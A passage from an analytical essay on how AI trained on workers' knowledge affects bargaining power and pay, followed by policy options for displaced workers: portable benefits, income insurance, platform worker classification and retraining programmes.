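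A bigger weakness is that the model assumes the employer cannot see effort. If it could, it would pay just enough to cover *c*, and the worker would lose both the surplus and the incentive to train the twin. Yet companies often train such systems on recordings of people at work, which can make effort easier to see. In the survey by Cullen and colleagues, 82 percent of workers said their employer tracked their performance and 26 percent said it recorded their screens. The model is a better fit for a consultant who delivers a report than for a call centre agent whose every minute is recorded.

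### Short-sighted workers and outdated twins

Many workers will not do this calculation. In a two-period version of the model, Wu and Sundararajan consider a worker who thinks only about the present. The employer sets the pay before the worker trains the twin, so the worker trains it as much as possible to make the current job easier.

Suppose the employer has set the pay for success at 25, and full training leads to the last row of the table. The worker now expects 13.5 from making an effort and 15 from letting the twin do the job, so the worker coasts. That is better than the original surplus of 10, but if *S* is 80, the employer replaces the worker in the next period. The training that brings the greatest immediate relief can therefore be the most dangerous. (If the employer foresees all this, the model has it pay nothing even in the first period. That is hard to take literally, because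 a worker who earns nothing from success has no reason to train the twin.)

An AI trained on an employee's work may not replace that employee for long. In 2023 Sundararajan told The Innovator that a company might train AI on an employee's documents, emails and contracts and ask it questions while the employee was on holiday. He called such systems "static twins" and a "short-term band-aid", because no company would want a version of an employee with only last year's knowledge.

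The 2025 paper expresses this remark mathematically. Without new training, the twin gets worse each period, as if the worker had trained it less. In the example with *S* = 80, the employer is better off rehiring the worker once the twin's chance of success falls from 0.60 to below about 0.56. Wu and Sundararajan expect a cycle in which the employer hires the worker for one period to retrain the twin, then uses the twin alone for several more.

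That is limited comfort for the worker, who would have only occasional work. The company might also update the twin with a colleague's knowledge, a possibility the model leaves out because it has only one worker.

### Whether employers still need workers' knowledge

Workers can bargain over training AI only if employers cannot get the same ability elsewhere. Wu and Sundararajan expected employers to need workers increasingly, partly because the "scaling laws" behind general-purpose AI were plateauing. These laws describe how models improve with more data and computing power.

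This premise has become much less plausible since May 2025, because general-purpose AI has improved very quickly. The systems that Furman would choose over PhD-level staff are general ones, not twins of particular economists. Some of the progress may have come from better methods rather than scale, so the narrow claim about scaling laws could still be right, but the cause makes little difference to a worker's bargaining position.

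The model shows how much this could hurt the worker who refused all training. Suppose *p*₁ = 0.8 and *c* = 10, and a new general model raises *p*₀ from 0.4 to 0.6 without the worker's help. The pay needed to motivate effort doubles to 50. At *S* = 100, the employer now earns 40 with the worker and 60 without, so refusing to train the twin has not protected the worker's job.

Employers still want some of what workers know. Cullen and colleagues argue that even very capable models would need examples from a particular workplace, such as how a company handles a difficult client. Ekelhart and colleagues discuss Meta's programme of recording employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents, which suggests that a leading AI company also sees a need for such examples. Workers probably keep most of their bargaining power over this local knowledge, but much less over general professional skill.

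Some people already sell their knowledge directly. Companies such as Mercor recruit professionals to write examples for AI models and grade the models' answers. Unlike the capital share Sundararajan proposed, this arrangement gives the expert a fee but no claim on the money the model later brings in. The US communications union CWA surveyed American data workers, who do this kind of work, and found that 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace their own.

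### Whether workers hold back

Those data workers carried on anyway, but others might refuse. In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers. Some watched a video explaining that AI can learn from records of people's work, and others watched a similar video without that information. The first group scored 35 percent higher on an index of unwillingness to share what they knew with their employer. They also said they would be more likely to slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that result was not statistically significant.

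These were only stated intentions. A later version of the study offered its 971 participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41 percent of those who saw the explanation turned down the bonus, compared with 25 percent of the others.

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had 61 professionals handle a realistic workplace task, such as an employee's complaint or a customer's demand for a discount, and explain their reasoning. Software then turned each person's answers and explanations into a reusable guide. Of the 31 people asked to share their guide with human colleagues, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share it with AI systems. The sample is small, and most people still agreed to share with AI.

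Given the experiments, some workers will quite likely hold back once they understand what their data can do. Refusing is often harder in a real job. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which 90 percent of US firms that collect data on workers said the workers could not opt out. The experiments also don't test Sundararajan's larger fear, that people will stop acquiring new skills, because they only measure whether people share the skills they already have.

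### Selling data alone or together

About two-thirds of the workers who saw the explanation in the 2025 survey wanted the right to sell their own data. (The draft gives about 70 percent in the text and 63.8 percent in a chart.) Only 46 percent liked the idea of owning their data jointly with colleagues, though in theory joint ownership protects them better.

Cullen and colleagues model a company that records its workers in one period and can use AI trained on the recordings in the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three equally skilled workers each produce 100 and bargain for half of what they add, so each earns 50. AI trained on any one of them can produce 60 in a vacant position. If the company owns the recordings, each worker adds only 40 beyond what the AI could produce, and earns 20.

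Individual ownership does not help these workers. If one refuses to sell their data, the company can train the same AI on data from the other two, so it loses nothing and each worker still earns 20. Cullen and colleagues prove that, with at least three equally skilled workers whose data are perfect substitutes, individual ownership leaves every worker worse off than if the AI did not exist. This is true even if the workers have all the bargaining power.

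If the three bargain together, the company gets neither their labour nor their data without a deal, so each earns 50 again. If the AI could produce 120, each would earn 60 under collective ownership and nothing under individual ownership.

The two models differ on how a better AI affects pay. In Wu and Sundararajan's model, a better twin can raise a worker's pay because it hides how much effort the worker makes. In Cullen and colleagues' model, an AI that the employer owns can only weaken the worker's position, because it gives the company an alternative. The little evidence available favours the second model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports that the investment firm Apollo found slower wage growth in occupations exposed to AI but no change in employment. Apollo did not test whether weaker bargaining power was the reason.

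Sundararajan's capital share is a form of individual ownership, so it would work best for people whose skills are hard to replace. A famous novelist can withhold something that no one else can sell, but an ordinary support agent has hundreds of colleagues who handle the same calls.

Payment can also speed up displacement. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform, like a stock photo site, that sells both creators' work and AI content trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales, or she will leave and withdraw her data. Once it has to share its AI revenue, she will stay for that income alone. The platform then raises the price of human work and lets AI take all her sales, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. Both creators earn more,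 while consumers lose.

That would be a success for Sundararajan's surgeon, who wants to retire on the returns. It would be much less welcome to someone who wants to keep working, and the Aspen essay itself ties people's identity to their productive abilities. The result also depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. Nobody can reliably remove one person's contribution from a trained model, so creators would need licences that expire or a steady supply of new work that the platform wants.

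Collective ownership has its own problems. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that highly skilled workers may not want to share equally with others, and that employers supply much of the equipment and knowledge behind the data. The union they describe also bargains with a single company that has no other source of data. If the company could buy similar recordings from a rival's staff, refusing to sell would give the union little leverage. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that researchers, journalists and other producers of information avoid this problem by forming industry-wide ventures to negotiate with AI companies. The 2023 actors' agreement is a modest precedent because it binds many studios at once.

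## Benefits and retraining for people who change occupations

Few people are likely to be able to live on payments for AI training data, so most of those whose occupations shrink will need other work. In 2023 Sundararajan told The Innovator that the most important public policy challenge of the next twenty years was helping people through *mid-career transitions*, in which someone established in one occupation moves to another. In his 2025 report for Brookings, he proposed ways to support these transitions through housing finance, benefits, income insurance and adult education.

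### The comparison with manufacturing

In the 2023 interview, Sundararajan said the transition caused by AI and robotics would be "at least twice as big" as the automation of manufacturing in the twentieth century. He did not say what he was counting or how he arrived at that estimate. He blamed much of today's political polarisation on the failure to create opportunities for laid-off factory workers in the 1980s and 1990s.

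In the earlier transition, according to the Brookings report, manufacturing fell from over 25 percent of the nonfarm workforce in 1960 to under 10 percent in 2020. Between 2000 and 2019 the United States lost about 300,000 manufacturing jobs a year, which Sundararajan calls small beside the 36 million people who voluntarily leave a job each year. He thinks the location of the losses mattered more than the total. In New England, manufacturing's share of employment fell from about 40 percent to under 10 percent, while in the South the number of factory jobs roughly kept pace with a fast-growing workforce.

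The comparison with people who quit makes the losses look milder than they were. Most people who quit expect to do better elsewhere, and their employer usually fills the vacancy, but when a factory closes, the jobs are gone. The regional point is still sound, because even twice the historical loss, or 600,000 jobs a year, would equal less than 2 percent of annual quits. National figures could therefore change little while some towns lost their main source of work.

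Sundararajan expects people in such towns to have trouble leaving, partly because of their mortgages. Suppose a family owes $230,000 on a house now worth $200,000. To sell it, they must find another $30,000 to repay the lender, perhaps just after one of them has lost a job. He cites research showing that homeowners are less likely to move after a shock to the local economy, especially if they would have to sell at a loss. A 2019 Brookings study found that automation threatened less-educated parts of the American heartland most, and a 2024 analysis of home equity found the largest shares of seriously underwater mortgages in the Midwest and South. He therefore wants federal financing to help owners with negative equity move.

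This overlap may not last. The 2019 study predates generative AI, and Sundararajan concedes that newer research suggests the pattern is shifting. Programmers are among the workers most exposed to language models, and many live in expensive coastal cities where homeowners have plenty of equity. Negative equity is also rare now. ATTOM, a property data company, classed only about one mortgaged home in forty as seriously underwater in 2024. Negative equity could quickly become more common in a town where a large employer closes and house prices fall, so the financing makes more sense as emergency help for local slumps than as a general aid to mobility.

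### Benefits that move with the worker

Someone who changes occupation may also leave regular employment, and most of the American safety net is designed for people with an employer. *Portable benefits* are benefits, such as pensions or sick pay, that belong to the worker and do not depend on one employer.

Sundararajan describes the present system as dividing duties among the employer, the employee and the state. He wants lawmakers to redivide these duties among the individual, the institution and the state, and to allow for people who have no institution to support them. Everyone would get basic protection whatever their work arrangement. Platforms would contribute less than employers do, because they usually take a cut of the provider's revenue in exchange for services rather than paying for labour, they have less control over how people work, and many providers use more than one platform.

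These reasons fit an app developer who sells through Google Play very well, but an Uber driver much less well, because Uber sets the fare and chooses the passenger. Sundararajan accepts that platforms differ in these ways, but he does not propose a contribution for any of them, and portability only lets people keep benefits that somebody has paid for.

He backed two federal bills. One of them, the Retirement Savings for Americans Act, would set up a national retirement scheme with federal matching contributions for people who have no employer or whose employer offers no plan. Palagashvili, in *Portable Benefits and the Future of Retirement Access for Independent Workers*, cites Pew research showing that over 70 percent of people who earn their main income from nontraditional work lack access to a workplace retirement plan. Members of both parties reintroduced the bill in spring 2025, as Senator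 John Hickenlooper's office announced in *Hickenlooper, Tillis, Smucker, Sewell Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Help Americans Save* (2025). By mid-2026 the Senate version had not advanced beyond referral to the Finance Committee, according to LegiList's *Retirement Savings for Americans Act of 2025* (2025).

The second bill would have given the Labor Department $20 million for experiments with portable benefits. Congress Docket's *Portable Benefits for Independent Workers Pilot Program Act* (2023) records no action on the House version after the day it was introduced in May 2023. That version lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025, a few months before Sundararajan's report listed the bill among "ongoing" federal efforts.

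"Safe harbor" bills have made more progress. Courts and regulators often treat benefits as a sign that a worker is an employee, so a company that helps a contractor pay for health insurance risks a lawsuit. A safe harbor law tells courts and regulators to ignore such contributions. In February 2026 a U.S. House committee sent one such bill, the *Modern Worker Security Act* (2026), to the full House. Littler's *Policy Week in Review* (2026) notes that bills that have not passed will lapse when the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

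States have moved faster. In July 2026 MBO Partners listed nine with portable benefits laws: Alabama, Georgia, Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah, West Virginia and Wyoming. New Hampshire became the tenth when its governor signed a bill on July 2, according to WorkCompCentral's *Governor Approves Portable Benefits Plans for Contractors* (2026). Idaho also lets companies deduct their contributions and exempts the money from the contractor's state income tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Idaho Enacts Portable Benefit Plan Act, Offering Tax Breaks for Contractors* (2026). These laws generally let companies decide whether to contribute.

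Pilot schemes run by DoorDash, which has backed such bills, give some idea of what companies will pay voluntarily. In Pennsylvania, Georgia and Maryland, the company added 4 percent of a courier's earnings before tips to an account the courier owned, according to Shortlister's *Is 2026 the Year of Portable Benefits?*. A courier who earned $15,000 before tips would get $600, which would not pay for many months of health insurance. About 4,400 couriers enrolled in Pennsylvania, and Governing's *Why Independent Workers — and the Companies That Hire Them — Need Portable Benefits* (2026) puts DoorDash's contributions there at over $1.3 million. If both figures cover the same period, the average contribution was about $300 per courier. Axios' *Republican senators unveil "portable benefits" bill for gig workers* (2025) calls the voluntary programmes "extremely modest".

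Labour advocates object to the effect on workers' legal status as well as to the small sums. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to unions, argues in *Workers need real security and flexibility, not pro-employer portable benefits proposals* that a federal safe harbor would help keep people who should be employees classified as contractors. A company could cite its small contributions while avoiding the much larger cost of employing them.

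Sundararajan's own examples are more demanding than these ten laws. He recommends studying Washington State, which in 2022 required ride-hailing companies to provide paid sick leave and workers' compensation to drivers who remain contractors. Some states also let self-employed people join public paid leave programmes, though the Center for American Progress' *Self-Employed Workers’ Access to State Paid Leave Programs in 2026* (2026) finds that these programmes need to be easier to use. Compulsory contributions and public programmes come much closer to his idea of protection for everyone than accounts to which companies don't have to contribute.

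### Insurance against uneven income

Portable benefits do not solve unpredictable income. Sundararajan measured how much incomes varied from 2003 to 2015 using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. The self-employed were 44 percent more likely than people in steady full-time employment to have both a 20 percent rise in income over one two-year period and a 20 percent fall over another. They were almost twice as likely to have both a rise and a fall of 50 percent.

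Sundararajan proposes a public or private fund to give independent workers some of the steadiness of a salary. They would pay in a small share of their income, and the fund would top up their earnings in any week or month when they fell below a personal minimum. He thinks a large pool of workers could smooth out income at least as well as an employer does, and that a steadier income would make it easier to get a mortgage.

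Suppose, with invented numbers, that a freelancer earns $1,000 in three weeks out of four and $400 in the fourth. If the fund guarantees a minimum of $700 a week, it pays $300 every four weeks, so it needs an average premium of $75 a week, or about 9 percent of income, before administrative costs. A minimum of $500 would cost only $25 a week, or about 3 percent, but would leave the freelancer with much less money in the fourth week.

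If 10,000 such freelancers have their bad weeks at different times, about 2,500 of them claim in any one week, and the fund pays out $750,000, the same amount it collects. But if a new AI product takes clients from all of them at once, claims rise to $3 million a week and premiums may fall. Pooling works well for ordinary swings in income, but the fund would need large reserves or government money to cover the large-scale displacement that Sundararajan expects.

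Another problem is that freelancers can choose to work less. An employer who pays a salary can usually see whether someone turns up, but a fund would find it hard to tell a courier who found no orders from one who took the week off. The fund could limit claims or require proof of a search for work, but this would reduce some of the flexibility that draws people to independent work. The survey data don't help much with these choices, because they record changes over two years rather than from week to week.

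For longer gaps, Sundararajan wants to extend unemployment insurance to the self-employed. States typically pay a few hundred dollars a week for 16 to 26 weeks, but independent workers mostly get nothing. He writes that the federal government briefly covered them during the pandemic through Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation (PEUC), but the programme that covered the self-employed and gig workers was Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, another part of the same 2020 law. PEUC gave extra weeks of benefits to people who had used up their regular ones. Both programmes ended in September 2021.

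PUA showed that states could pay self-employed people on a very large scale. But at first applicants only had to certify their own eligibility, and the Labor Department later estimated that over a third of the payments were improper. A permanent programme would need reliable earnings records, which platforms already have for their providers but nobody has for a gardener with forty private customers. It would also need a new source of money, since employers pay nearly all the taxes that fund ordinary unemployment insurance.

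### Whether platform workers should be employees

Lawmakers could give many platform workers these protections more directly by treating them as employees. The law professor William Gould explains in *Stanford’s William Gould on Proposition 22* (Stanford Law School, 2020) that the California Supreme Court's 2018 *Dynamex* decision presumes workers are employees. California's 2019 law AB5 extended the court's "ABC test". Under this test, a company can treat someone as a contractor only if it shows that the person is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work.

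Sundararajan calls AB5 "misguided" and argues that it imagines a world in which every platform worker is an employee. His argument is strongest for people whom no such law can help, such as an illustrator with a dozen small clients. None of those clients could sensibly become the illustrator's employer, so a safety net that requires one will always leave the illustrator out. However, his description of AB5 is unfair, because the law exempts many professions and lets companies use contractors who pass its test.

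The main argument for reclassification is financial. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that a typical truck driver whom a company wrongly treats as a contractor loses as much as $23,266 a year in pay and benefits, and a construction worker as much as $20,399. In November 2020 California's voters approved Proposition 22, which exempted app-based drivers from AB5 and gave them a narrower set of benefits. Its backers promised drivers at least $15.60 an hour. Before the vote, researchers at the UC Berkeley Labor Center estimated that loopholes would reduce the real guarantee to $5.64, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The passage of California's Proposition 22*. The difference shows how much the guarantee depends on which hours and expenses count. Sundararajan, by contrast, credits California in his Aspen essay with extending parts of the safety net to platform workers.

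Opponents reply that companies will offer less work if it costs more. Palagashvili writes that reclassification reduces work opportunities and that about 80 percent of independent workers prefer to stay independent. In a 2024 working paper, Palagashvili and colleagues at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, found that self-employment fell by about 10 percent and total employment by about 4 percent in the occupations AB5 affected. These declines are a serious warning for freelance professions, but they are weaker evidence about Uber, because Proposition 22 exempted its drivers a year after AB5 took effect and the pandemic disrupted most of that year.

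The European Union has chosen a narrower rule than the one Sundararajan criticizes. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, though the company can try to prove otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite the European Commission's estimate that companies misclassify one in five platform workers. In a survey of about 1,000 French delivery workers, respondents earned an average of less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the minimum wage.

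The directive also regulates the software that platforms use to manage workers, whether or not those workers are employees. Platforms must explain how automated systems judge workers, and a human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone. Sundararajan's report has nothing similar, though losing an account can end a platform worker's income overnight. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third of those surveyed had lost access to an account at least once, and platforms later cleared nearly half of that group of wrongdoing.

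Sundararajan's own account of platforms supports a test like Europe's. He distinguishes platforms by features such as who sets prices and who assigns customers, and a court would examine much the same facts to decide whether a platform controls someone's work. He can argue for portable benefits without rejecting reclassification, because a country could treat the most dependent workers as employees and build portable benefits for everyone else.

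It is too early to know how well the directive works. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). They were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Companies may also find ways around the directive. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) call for Germany to ban subcontracted labour in food delivery, because a courier's formal employer there can be an intermediary rather than the platform. German law does not yet address this use of intermediaries.

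In February 2026 the U.S. Labor Department proposed returning to a more business-friendly test for contractors, as Foley & Lardner's *Reclassifying Employees to Independent Contractors Just Became Easier* explains, while New Jersey wrote the stricter ABC test into law. California, Illinois and Massachusetts have passed laws that let ride-hailing drivers form unions without becoming employees, and Massachusetts certified the first such union in May 2026, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026). This arrangement is close to the collective bargaining Sundararajan wanted for providers in 2018.

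### The transition bundle

Benefits can support people during a gap in work, but those people still have to get into a new occupation. Sundararajan distinguishes between employees who move to a new occupation in the same organisation and people who must find a new employer or new clients. Ordinary company training can work for the first group, because the company knows which job it is preparing them for. In 2023 he told The Innovator that 80 to 90 percent of occupational changes would also require a change of organisation.

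Companies have little reason to pay to train workers for jobs at other businesses, since those businesses get the trained workers. Sundararajan admits that retraining is easier to justify to shareholders when workers stay at the company. He suggests that companies form alliances to hire each other's departing workers, and expects the public to reward this eventually, as he thinks it came to reward spending on sustainability. That seems optimistic for a company that is cutting jobs to save money. His proposal for public funding is more convincing, and existing programmes leave gaps it could fill. Altman and Schrag (2025), in *Workforce development policy in the US*, explain that older federal programmes focus on specific populations, and EntreWorks' *Rethinking Workforce Transitions* notes that mid-career and higher-skilled workers have generally not been a priority.

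Sundararajan models his retraining proposal on the American university, which gives students much more than courses. They discover possible careers, meet people who may later help them, get advice from older students and leave with a credential that employers recognise. Someone with a family to support can't spend four years on this, so he proposes a shorter *transition bundle*. It begins by helping people find a suitable occupation, perhaps with software that matches their skills to other jobs. It then provides short courses, mentoring, a professional network, a recognised credential and job placement. He points to Laboratoria, a South American organisation whose six-month programme prepares women, many of them from domestic work, for jobs in programming and data science.

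Sundararajan prefers mentors who have recently made the same change of occupation, because a displaced worker can identify with them more easily than with senior experts. He bases this on his ongoing research but gives no results.

He would also teach future freelancers how to run a business. Suppose a platform advertises work at $40 an hour and takes a 10 percent commission, which leaves $36. If the freelancer spends one unpaid hour finding clients for every three paid hours, the rate falls to $27 per hour worked. Self-employment tax reduces it to about $23, before income tax. A person who compares the advertised $40 with an old salary could switch to freelancing and earn much less than expected.

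### Evidence from randomised trials

Researchers have tested programmes much like this bundle in randomised trials. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials of programmes that train low-wage workers for a particular industry and add career advice, personal support and help with finding a job. Earnings gains ranged from a little over a tenth to about a third or more, mainly because participants moved into better-paid jobs.

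Three of the best-known programmes had very different costs. WorkAdvance ran at four training providers, and the research organisation MDRC evaluated it. Project QUEST in San Antonio supports adults through community college courses, mostly in health care. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of training, a six-month internship and a stipend.

| Programme | Approximate gain in yearly earnings | Approximate cost per participant |
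|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | $1,900 in the second year | $5,200 to $6,700 |
| Project QUEST | $5,000 by the ninth year | $10,000 |
| Year Up | Over $7,000 after several years | $28,000 |

Another large trial supports Sundararajan's claim that new skills are only a modest part of a successful transition. Mathematica, a research company, studied the main federal job programmes of the early 2010s in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017). One group received only basic services such as job listings, a second also got one-to-one help from staff, and a third got both and could receive funding for training. One-to-one help raised earnings. Access to training funding added little or nothing over the following 30 months, though that period included time spent in class.

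The trials provide weaker evidence that retraining would help the people Sundararajan has in mind. Most participants were poor or young and had few qualifications, so a better job could raise their pay considerably. A 50-year-old graphic designer who loses a well-paid occupation may do well just to match the old salary. Programmes also screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so the results may not apply to everyone an industry lays off. Even among the applicants selected, results varied by provider. In WorkAdvance, participants at Per Scholas, which trains people for technology jobs, gained about $3,700 in the second year, while those at another New York provider gained little.

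Cost is another obstacle. Sundararajan cites McKinsey's estimate that 12 million Americans will need a new occupation by 2030. At the prices in the table, retraining all of them would cost roughly $60 billion to $340 billion, not including any replacement for the wages that people with families would give up during training.

The programmes also depended on knowing which jobs would be available. Per Scholas made its gains by preparing people for entry-level IT work when employers wanted more of it. AI can now do much of that work, and young people's employment is falling behind in exposed occupations, according to the Stanford payroll data. A bundle with excellent mentors and placement staff could still send people into an occupation that is about to shrink.
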